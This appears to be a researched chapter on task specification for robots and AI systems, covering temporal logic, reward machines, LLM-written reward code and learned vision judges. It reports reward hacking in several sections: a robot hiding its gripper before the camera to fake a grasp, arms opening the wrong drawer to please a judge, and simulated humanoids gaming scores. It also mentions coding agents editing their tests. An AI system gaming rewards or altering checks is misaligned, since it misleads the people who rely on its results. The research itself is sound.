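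Tests can help check whether a long specification matches the intended behavior. In another part of the Anthropic and Theorem project, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. That description could itself have been wrong, so the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases. Such a comparison needs an existing program that does the right thing, and most new software does not have one.

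As AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove takes up a growing share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications and models of the system are now the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and timing faults. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs, because writing a formal description makes hidden assumptions explicit. But the model had chosen both the description and the properties to check, so the exercise could not show whether the code was correct.

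## Robot tasks written in temporal logic

A postcondition covers only the end of a run. For a robot, what happens on the way often matters just as much, and some of its duties never finish. Suppose someone tells a household robot to reach the kitchen, then the charger, and never enter a wet area. A robot standing at the charger may have skipped the kitchen or rolled through a puddle, so its final position doesn't settle whether it did the task. Temporal logic can express conditions on a whole sequence of events. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used version, the task is:

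F(*k* ∧ F *c*) ∧ G(¬*w*)

The letters stand for facts that are either true or false at each time step: *k* for "the robot is in the kitchen", *c* for "the robot is at the charger" and *w* for "the robot is in a wet area". The other symbols combine these facts:

- ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".
- F means "eventually": what follows is true now or at some later step.
- G means "always": what follows is true now and at every later step.

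The first half requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some step and then reach the charger. The second half requires it to stay out of wet areas at every step.

LTL also has the operators X, "at the next step", and U, "until". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is in use, and visit the break room at least once. This fits on one line:

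G F *o*₁ ∧ G F *o*₂ ∧ G(*busy* ⇒ ¬*r*) ∧ F *b*

Here *o*₁, *o*₂, *r* and *b* each stand for being in one of the four rooms. "G F" means "again and again without end", and ⇒ means "if ... then".

### Writing the formula down

Even the short formula for the household robot may not mean what its author expects. It lets the robot visit the charger first, as long as it returns there after the kitchen. To rule this out, the owner has to add ¬*c* U *k*, "not at the charger until in the kitchen". F sets no deadline, so a robot that takes a year can still satisfy the formula. Because G applies forever, the robot violates the formula if it crosses a wet floor a month after finishing its errand. Signal temporal logic, an extension that Manganaris and colleagues also describe, adds time limits and measured quantities. The owner could use it to require the robot to reach the kitchen "within 600 seconds"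 and to define "wet" as a moisture reading above some threshold.

There is little evidence on how well untrained people would write such formulas. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways of stating a task that are simpler than temporal logic. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They described each behavior both as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and as a reward (a table of points for taking certain actions when certain facts are true). Most participants found goals easier, but only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards.

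The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the video ended with the suitcase on the floor. They were describing steps, but a goal of this kind can specify only the final state. Temporal logic can express steps in order, as in F(*holding* ∧ F *delivered*). This suggests that it may suit the way people think about tasks, but not that they would write the formulas correctly.

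Rani and colleagues reduced the problem by highlighting the facts that became false in the videos. Five new participants then got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. Reading was easier than writing, as another 15 people who saw a goal or a reward picked the matching video out of three 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. An engineer could therefore draft the formula and show the owner example runs to confirm it. However, the study was small, and its tasks were simple and involved no chance.

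### A state machine that gives rewards

A program can check the formula while the robot moves by storing only which of four states the task is in, instead of the whole history. The table assumes that the charger is not in the kitchen and that "wet" overrides the other labels.

| State | Meaning | If "kitchen" | If "charger" | If "wet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kitchen not reached yet | Go to 1 | Stay | Go to 3 |
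| 1 | Kitchen reached, charger still to come | Stay | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2 | Charger reached after the kitchen | Stay | Stay | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Wet area entered | Stay | Stay | Stay |

If the robot passes the charger, then the kitchen, then the charger again, the machine goes from state 0 to 1 to 2, because the first visit to the charger doesn't change its state. A run satisfies the formula if the machine reaches state 2 and stays there forever.

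Engineers call such a machine an automaton, and standard tools build one from any LTL formula. Small formulas usually give small machines, but in the worst case the size grows like 2^(2ⁿ), where *n* is the length of the formula, which is 16 for *n* = 2 and about 4 billion for *n* = 5. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, avoid building the machine. They train a network to predict from the robot's history whether it will satisfy the formula, and they use the network's internal features in place of the machine's state. In simulations with a four-legged robot, this worked better than methods that use an automaton. The reward still comes from an exact check of each finished run, so an error in the predictor can slow learning but cannot make a failed run count as a success.

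The automaton becomes a reward machine when each transition carries a reward. For the household robot, a designer might give 0.2 points for moving from state 0 to state 1, 1 point for moving from 1 to 2, and nothing for any other transition. The machine never returns from 1 to 0, so the robot can earn the 0.2 points only once. If the designer instead gave 0.2 points for every entry into the kitchen, the robot could earn more by repeatedly leaving and re-entering.

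The machine's state also serves as the robot's memory. In the hallway between the two rooms, the robot should turn towards the kitchen in state 0 and towards the charger in state 1. A rule based only on the robot's position cannot do both. Training therefore treats each combination of position and machine state as a separate situation. With 100 positions and four machine states, there are 400 situations, and ordinary reinforcement learning works on them.

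Without a formula, the designer would have to balance the points by hand, which is hard to get right. In an example from *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025), a robot in a small simulated grid had to reach a flag without stepping on water, and each move had a 10% chance of slipping. The robot took a shortcut through the water if the penalty for stepping on it was too small, and never left its starting square if the penalty was too large. Only penalties between about 0.5 and 4 points gave the robot its best chance of doing the task, and that range changed with another setting, the discount factor.

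Turning a formula into rewards does not remove this last difficulty. Most training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ below 1 for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot can take a 10-step route across a floor that is wet one time in five, or a 50-step route that is always dry. If only the final point counts, the routes are worth:

- short route: 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72
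- dry route: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Training favors the short route, even though that route satisfies the formula only 80% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that no translation of "eventually reach this place" into discounted rewards can preserve the best behavior in every environment.

Designers often stop a training run when the machine reaches its final state. The robot then gets no practice avoiding wet floors after it has charged, even though G(¬*w*) still applies.

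The program that turns formulas into rewards is also part of the trusted base. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reports that one of the first such translations, from 2014, was not entirely correct. Other researchers published counterexamples in 2019.

### What each language can express

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whether north, south, east or west. No such reward makes these four behaviors better than all others.

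A smaller case shows why. Suppose a robot repeatedly passes two junctions, and its owner accepts turning left at the first and right at the second, or the reverse, but nothing else. If both behaviors are to earn the highest possible reward, left and right must be equally good at each junction. But then turning left at both earns just as much, which the owner doesn't accept.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to determine whether a suitable reward exists for a task in a small, fully described environment. They tried it on random tasks in environments with a few states, and in nearly every setting they tested, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples.

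The result depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the robot's last move, a penalty for changing direction is enough, and a reward machine can supply this kind of memory. LTL can express the grid task directly if each move is one of the facts in the formula:

G *north* ∨ G *south* ∨ G *east* ∨ G *west*

where ∨ means "or".

But LTL cannot replace rewards altogether. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They counted one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it could produce every ranking of behaviors that the other could. LTL, reward machines, long-run average reward and two modified kinds of reward can each express an objective that the other four cannot.

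An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so in a world without chance it can only sort routes into good and bad. It cannot rank 10-, 20- and 30-minute routes from best to worst, which a reward can do easily. Discounted rewards always favor speed, while F only requires that the goal be reached eventually. Subramani and colleagues found some languages that can express everything the others can, but they suspect that nobody can train systems on these in general.

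LTL also cannot express some simple requests. Yang points out that "reach the goal, then retrace your steps" is one of them. A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so it cannot check that a robot brings back exactly as many cups as it took out when there may be any number of cups. A formula can only specify when facts must be true, so someone has to define "tidy" before a formula can require that the table eventually be tidy.

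### Why "eventually" and "never" are hard to learn

A formula that states the task exactly would be most useful if training came with a guarantee. The usual guarantee is that the result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, we can specify a number of practice steps *N* after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. *N* can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the size of the environment, but not on the probabilities of events in the environment, which nobody knows in advance.

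In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that this guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Reach the kitchen within 15 steps" meets this condition, but the household robot's formula does not, because the robot may still reach the charger or enter a wet area after any number of steps.

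Yang's explanation uses two environments that a learner cannot tell apart. For the household robot, these could be two houses where it starts in front of two stuck doors. Each push opens the chosen door with probability *p*. One door leads to the kitchen and the charger, and the other to a flooded cellar with no way out. In the second house, the doors are swapped. A robot that keeps pushing the kitchen door is certain to succeed eventually, while one that keeps pushing the cellar door always fails. Until a door opens during practice, the robot can only guess which is which.

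The chance that no door opens in *N* pushes is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To learn the right door with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the robot needs

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

For δ = 5%, this is 230 pushes if *p* is 1%, about 2,300 if *p* is 0.1%, and 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. Since *p* is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of pushes is enough for every house.

A deadline removes the problem because it limits how much a wrong guess can lower the chance of success. Suppose the robot has only 15 steps and *p* is 0.1%. Even the right door then opens in at most 1.5% of runs, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 1.5 percentage points. If *p* is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot will find the right door with a moderate amount of practice.

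The theorem is about the worst case, and a robot may still learn F and G tasks well in an ordinary house. Yang also ran existing algorithms on environments like the two houses, and the algorithms needed more practice as *p* shrank. This matters most for "never" conditions, which people often write with rare events in mind. For example, a robot that has not encountered a wet floor in training has learned little about avoiding one.

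Researchers have several ways around the theorem:

- **Set a deadline.** This gives the full guarantee. Written in plain LTL, "stay dry for 100 steps" takes 100 terms, but special languages make such conditions short.
- **Let the operators expire.** Geometric LTL gives each operator a random time limit, for example 15 steps on average. Yang proved that this version is learnable, as are discounted reward machines. But "never enter a wet area" then means "not before a random time limit".
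- **Assume something about the environment.** If the designers know the smallest probability of any possible event, they can calculate how much practice is enough.
- **Accept a guarantee in the limit.** The robot becomes optimal eventually, but nobody can say when.

In 2026, Palasamudram and colleagues gave a guarantee in the limit. In stage *k*, their algorithm assumes that no possible event has a probability below 1/2^*k*, and it practices long enough to get a PAC guarantee, with ε and δ set to 1/2^*k*, if that assumption is right. If the rarest event has a probability of 0.1%, the assumption is right from stage 10 onwards, because 1/2¹⁰ is just below 0.001.

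As ε shrinks, it eventually falls below the gap between the best behavior and the next best. From then on, any nearly optimal behavior the algorithm considers must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. So after some stage, every behavior the algorithm produces is optimal. The proof covers goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states", to which other LTL formulas can be reduced.

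This result is stronger than earlier guarantees of its kind, which showed only that the chance of success approaches the best possible value. But the stage at which the behavior becomes optimal depends on the unknown probabilities, so an engineer looking at the robot after stage 12 cannot tell whether the robot has reached that stage. For someone deciding whether to put the robot in a house, a formula with a deadline and a known error is usually more useful.

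### The camera underneath the formula

So far we have assumed that the facts in the formula are correct. On a real robot they come from the labelling function, which relies only on sensor readings. A kitchen is easy to recognize from a map, but the robot probably needs a trained model that processes camera images to label a floor as wet or dry. The formula's "never" then depends on a model that is sometimes wrong.

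Small error rates add up quickly. If the camera model mislabels the floor in 1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

To bring this down to 5%, the model could make only about one error in 3,900 steps.

The machine remembers its state, so a single labeling error affects the rest of the run. If the model calls a dry floor wet, the machine goes to state 3 and stays there, and a perfect run counts as a failure. If the model misses a puddle, the machine stays in state 2, and a failed run counts as a success. If the model wrongly reports "kitchen", the robot heads for the charger without having been to the kitchen and still earns the full reward. If the camera view from some spot in the hallway reliably produces that false label, training can teach the robot to go there, which is a form of reward hacking.

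More images help only if their errors are independent. With a majority vote over three independent images at each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of an error in 200 steps falls from 87% to about 6%. But a shiny tile that looks wet in one image will probably look wet in the next two.

A proof that the robot satisfies G(¬*w*) therefore shows only that the label "wet" never appears in the sequence that the labelling function produces. The robot could still cross a wet floor that the function fails to label, or a narrow puddle between two readings. To extend the proof to the floor, engineers would need a mathematical model of floors, light and cameras, and that model could be wrong too. Yang's theorems also take the labelling function as given.

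Much of the research on reward machines has assumed perfect labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this assumption unrealistic, because robot sensors "are seldom perfect", and presents a method for learning the machine from unreliable labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) bases rewards on beliefs about the machine's state instead of a definite state.

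A calculation for the household robot shows what such a belief looks like. Suppose it is in the kitchen 5% of the time, and the camera model recognizes the kitchen in 99% of cases but also reports it in 1% of other places. When the model reports "kitchen", the chance that the robot is really there is

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

A plain reward machine would move to state 1 as if this were certain. A robot that tracks beliefs would assign 84% to state 1 and 16% to state 0, and a second look could be worth the time. The result is a probability rather than a guarantee, and its accuracy depends on the error rates used to calculate it.

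Labels can also be accurate but too coarse. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a simulated building with nine rooms in which a robot had to pass through a middle region on the way to its goal. Part of that region was a trap the robot could not escape. A robot that entered the trap had reached the middle region as required, but it could no longer reach the goal. For the household robot, the equivalent would be a "kitchen" label that includes a pantry whose door locks from outside.

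The AutoSpec program examines the runs that failed and tightens the specification, for example by removing the trap from the region. If that is not enough, it can add an intermediate stop or an alternative route. Every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the changes cannot weaken the original requirement. For the same reason, AutoSpec cannot correct a specification that was too strict or described the wrong task.

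### From simulated switches to a real arm

Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, tested a method that gives a robot a new formula without retraining it. From demonstrations, one network learns to propose short movements, and a second learns to predict which labels each movement will lead to. When someone supplies a formula, a program turns it into an automaton and chooses among the proposed movements. The score of a movement is

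score = Σ P(*q*) · γ^*d*(*q*),

where P(*q*) is the predicted probability that the movement takes the machine to state *q*, and *d*(*q*) is the number of transitions from *q* to the final state. States from which success is impossible count as 0.

With γ = 0.9, the household robot's states 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Suppose the robot is in state 0 and can choose between two movements. The first has a 95% chance of leading to the kitchen and a 5% chance of leading to a wet floor, so it scores 0.855. The second has a 70% chance of leading to the kitchen and a 30% chance of leading to the charger first, which is harmless but makes no progress, so it scores 0.873. The robot chooses the second, safer movement. But if the only alternative were certain to make no progress, it would score 0.81, and the robot would take the 5% risk. The score therefore turns the formula's absolute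 "never" into a trade-off. Zoellner and colleagues state that their controller looks only one label ahead and does not guarantee that the robot satisfies every formula.

In a simple simulation, the demonstrations showed a point moving to one of four colored regions. The method then succeeded in every run on sequences of up to five regions and on three more complicated formulas. On those three formulas, the best of the other methods succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs.

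In a harder simulation, a robot arm could operate a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. The networks learned from six hours of people operating the arm freely. The arm attempted each of six instructions that combined several actions 50 times, and satisfied the whole formula in 94.3% of runs on average.

Two of the older methods plan a sequence of states together with the movements that should produce it. On single goals, such as closing the drawer, the planned states satisfied the formula in 100% of trials, but the arm mostly failed when it carried out the movements. Optimizing the plan to contain a closed drawer gave the methods no information about how to push it shut. A fact that is only true or false doesn't indicate how close a movement came to making it true, so Zoellner and colleagues trained a network to predict the outcome of each movement.

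Some conditions do have a natural measure of closeness, such as the distance to a forbidden region. For three such conditions, the group added a step that adjusts each movement to increase the margin of safety. The share of runs that completed the task and met the condition rose from 14% to 92.7%.

The group then used a real arm, a UR5e, with 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers, pouring into a left bowl, a right bowl or both, and putting the box down. They tested four instructions 20 times each, two of them with added safety conditions. The method did substantially better than one that ranked movements by a hand-written measure of progress. A fifth instruction was to pick up the box and then pour left and right in turn forever:

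F(*grabbed* ∧ G F(*left* ∧ F *right*))

The arm succeeded in all five trials, although no demonstration had contained such a cycle. A method that works only 55% of the time would still pass all five about 5% of the time, so the trials are weak evidence of reliability. The group stopped each trial after three full cycles, since no experiment can confirm that the arm would repeat the cycle forever.

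The simulated arm had exact labels, because a program could read the position of the switch or drawer directly from the simulator. On the real arm, a trained vision model estimated the position and angle of the cracker box, and the labels came from that estimate. The label for "pour left" therefore describes only how the box is held, so an empty box tilted over the left bowl could get the same label. To find out whether any crackers had landed in the bowl, the robot would need another label, and probably another learned model to supply it.

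## Robot rewards from programs and from learned vision

A robot in training can need verdicts on thousands of attempts, which is more than a person can comfortably watch. In a simulator, a program can calculate each verdict from the exact positions of the objects. Alternatively, a learned judge can score camera images of the attempt. Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf. A reward program could look like this:

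```
def reward(cup, shelf, gripper):
    gap = distance(cup.base, shelf.spot)
    near = exp(-10 * gap)
    placed = gap < 0.02 and cup.tilt < 5 and gripper.is_open
    return near + 5 * placed
```

The goal, `placed`, is met when the cup is within 2 centimeters of the chosen spot, it tilts by less than 5 degrees, and the gripper has let go. A robot that moves at random almost never achieves this, so `placed` alone would give it nothing to learn from. The term `near` helps because it grows as the cup approaches the spot, from 0.007 at half a meter to 0.37 at 10 centimeters and 0.82 at 2 centimeters. Engineers call this a dense reward. Without `placed`, the robot could earn 90% of the maximum by holding the cup 1 centimeter above the shelf forever.

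A learned judge needs only the images and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". Nobody has to define "on", and a new task requires only a new instruction. The judge can also work in a real kitchen, where no program can look up the position of the cup.

### Eureka and its loop

Dense rewards are hard to write. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not the best possible. An earlier system had a language model assemble rewards from ready-made parts. Eureka let the model write any code it liked, and most later systems copy its loop:

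1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. A simulated robot trains on each program from scratch.
3. A separate program, the task score, measures how well each trained robot does the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward program, its task score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.

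Each Eureka run went through this loop five times and produced 80 reward programs, and the group did five runs for each task. The model uses the record in step 4 to decide what to fix. For the cup, the record might show `near` climbing to 0.9 while `placed` stays at zero, which suggests the robot carries the cup to the shelf but never lets go. When the group gave GPT-4 only the task score, results on nine of the tasks fell by an average of 28.6%.

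The group compared Eureka's rewards with those that the designers of 29 simulated tasks had written. Eureka's did at least as well on 24 tasks (83%), and the average normalized improvement was 52%. Many of its rewards had little in common with the human ones, and a few tended to rise when the human reward fell. Experts had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka had the advantage of being able to train hundreds of robots per task and keep the best.

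People wrote the task score that step 3 uses to choose which reward program to keep. Eureka therefore automates the dense part of the reward, `near` in the cup example, but a person still has to supply `placed`. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting robot was a little slower than the one Eureka trained for the score alone, but most of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

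### Better searches and odd behavior

Each reward program requires a full training run, which can take hours, so later systems try to learn more from each run. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined one run of an older method and found that 79% of its reward programs never influenced a later attempt. They let an AI agent look through the complete history of attempts and decide what to try next. On ten tasks for a pair of simulated hands, its success rate was 29.9% higher than the average of five other methods. The agent could read the scores but had no tool that could run or change the scoring program, so it could not cheat the way coding agents do when they edit their tests.

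Many other refinements seem to matter little. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) gave six published methods the same training budget and found that most differences between them were within the margin of error. Only four of the 30 design choices they tested clearly helped.

They also checked whether a high score meant good behavior. Among 67 simulated humanoids trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hopping backwards or rocking in place earned about as much. In another task, where a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch, one trained arm scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object. The reward programs read the simulator's state without error, but their writers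 had left out part of what they wanted.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

Engineers need a reward program only during training. Once a robot has learned to walk in simulation, they can copy its controller to a physical robot without the reward program. This transfer is difficult because the simulator's friction, weights and motors never quite match the real ones.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, adapted Eureka to deal with this. They first asked GPT-4 for a reward that also encourages safe, smooth movement, since a simulated robot can raise its score by overworking its motors. They then changed one physical property of the simulation at a time to find the range in which the trained robot still coped. Within those ranges, GPT-4 chose which properties to vary during a second round of training, a technique called domain randomization. The group produced 16 controllers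 this way and ran them all on a small four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 meters per second:

| Training | Speed of the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Plain Eureka reward, fixed physics | 0.0 |
| DrEureka reward, fixed physics | 1.21 |
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 controllers | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 controllers | 1.83 |

The average is the fairer comparison with the human design, because the group found the best controller only by trying all 16 on the real robot. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without the preliminary tests, 15 of the 16 controllers moved so jerkily that they were dangerous. In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube an average of 4.67 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human design, but it dropped the cube sooner on average.

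The simulation does not have to be fully accurate. The group also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, although the simulator could not model the ball's bounce accurately. With a loose strap for support, the real robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, and once for more than four minutes outdoors.

By 2026, AI agents were running much more of this process. In *HARBOR* (2026), agents set up the training in four different simulators and adjusted the simulated physics until it matched recordings of the real robot. Success rates were between 88.5% and 100% in one simulator, IsaacLab, but only moderate on physical robots. The agents had the most trouble in a simulator where they could not find physical settings that gave stable control. *From Digital to Physical* (2026) reports that a coding agent raised average success on four physical tasks from 51%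 to 68%, a larger gain than in simulation (53% to 64%). Some of that training used data from the real robots.

Reward code that works well in a simulator may not make sense for real movements. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested reward code on recordings of a physical robot under human control. For each pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the code should give the success the higher reward. Code that a language model wrote in one try did so about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With guidance from a causal reward world model, the figure was 96.5%.

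### Measuring a real cup

A simulator stores the cup's position in memory and updates it when the cup moves, but a real cup's position has to be measured. A controller may still need that position to choose its actions, even when it no longer needs a reward. In *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned in simulation to put a box in a cupboard. The real robot needed a depth camera to track the box, and it succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts.

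Instruments can restore much of the lost exactness:

| Question | Instrument | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cup upright on the shelf? | Printed markers on both, which a camera can locate precisely | The gripper hides a marker |
| Did the robot press too hard? | Force sensor in the wrist | The elbow hits something |
| Did any crackers land in the bowl? | Scale under the bowl | The arm rests on the bowl |
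| How far open is the drawer? | Position sensor on the slide | Every drawer needs its own sensor |

These readings have errors, but engineers can measure and allow for them. If a cup has to be within 20 millimeters of its spot and the marker system is accurate to 2 millimeters, the program can accept only readings below 18 millimeters, so that measurement error does not cause it to pass a misplaced cup. The program can also prevent some tricks, such as pressing on the bowl to earn reward, by reading the scale only after the arm has moved away.

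Force readings can also improve the movement itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, describes an experiment in which the same language model wrote programs for a real arm with and without force data. The arm opened a drawer in 10 out of 10 attempts with the data and 4 out of 10 without it. For turning a door handle, the results were 10 out of 10 with the data and 1 out of 10 without it.

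No instrument measures whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly. A program could require the shirt to fit in a 25 by 35 centimeter rectangle and be less than 4 centimeters high, but a crumpled shirt pressed flat with its sleeves tucked underneath would pass. More rules about edges and creases would reject that shirt but still accept other badly folded ones, and people disagree about what counts as neat. A programmed reward can be wrong even for a coarser goal. Li, Luo and colleagues mention an AI-written reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it.

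### Judges that score video

For goals like the shirt, a learned judge is the practical choice. A visual success detector outputs yes or no, while a visual reward model outputs a score that often reflects partial progress.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project with DeepMind, produced an early and famous failure as well as a success. People repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a simulated robot. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on those predictions. This worked very well for a backflip, which took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward program for the same trick, but the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

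But in another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera. From the camera's view it appeared to be holding the object, so people preferred those clips. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which solved this problem. A program that computed the reward could have avoided it, because the simulator had the exact positions of the gripper and the object.

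Today's judges are usually vision-language models, which take images and text together. Most robot recordings show successes, which makes them poor training data for a judge until failures are added. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from existing videos of successes. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short before the task was finished. Each example got a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and other AI models filtered out examples with doubtful scores.

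This produced 45,072 training examples and a test set of 2,831, each checked by people. The group trained two judges on the training examples. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.67 points on the five-point scale, the best result among 22 models from 2025 or early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was just behind at 0.69, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was at 0.91. Without the invented failures, the smaller judge's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

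The group then trained a real arm on two tasks it had not practiced before. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward and the person could be partly chance, but the gain over no training is large. The Gemini model's mistakes help explain its poor results. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel, much like the 2017 error.

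Average error is a useful guide to such a judge, since more accurate judges generally produced better robots in the group's simulated tests. But it does not show whether a robot can learn behavior that triggers the judge's errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot was trained to assemble a nut using rewards from a vision-language model. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing judge, reports a similar weakness in RoboReward. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot trained on those scores often dropped a toy corn cob into the dish rack instead of the pot.

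### The right drawer and the wrong one

In those cases, the failure was easy to notice because the robot did badly. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that hides behind improvement. A simulated arm had to open the middle one of several drawers. The group trained copies of the same controller, some on the scores of a learned judge and others on a program that read from the simulator how far the middle drawer was open. They then tried some of the controllers on a real arm, 120 times for each reward:

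| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Program | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

"Wrong drawer" counts attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer and failed at the task. Both learned judges made the arm better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

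The usual test of the judge would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involves the wrong drawer. The overall figure is high because the arm achieves very little in most failures, which makes them easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard formula for training that keeps a controller close to its starting point. The share of attempts with a given outcome changes roughly like this:

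new share ∝ old share · *e*^(score / β),

where β is large if training is cautious and small if it is aggressive. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong drawers 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32. That leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. With β = 0.5, and with every attempt at the average score for its outcome, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, close to what happened. The judge does not have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It is enough that the wrong drawer scores better than the attempts it replaces.

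This gives designers a test to run before training. They let the untrained controller make a few hundred attempts, have a person or a program label the outcomes, and compare the judge's average scores for each type of outcome. The direction of the effect matched this rule in all nine of the group's studies, and in seven the group had predicted it in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a bright red cube with a similar cube beside it. For one arrangement of the cubes, the rule predicted trouble, and training on Robometer raised the share of wrong cubes from 20% to 69%.

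### Combining the two

The group corrects the images that Robometer scores, using the simulator's exact record of the scene. After each attempt, a program copies the final state of the simulation, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show it closed, so opening it earns no reward.

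With this combined reward, the arm did as well in simulation as with the exact program, succeeding 31.3% of the time and choosing the wrong drawer 16.0% of the time. On the real arm, the figures were 18.3% and 10.8%. In the stacking task, the arm stopped choosing wrong cubes and success rose from 19% to 82%. As a control, the group rendered the images again without moving anything back, and the problem remained. The combination needs a simulator only during training, but a program still needs information about which objects the instruction names.

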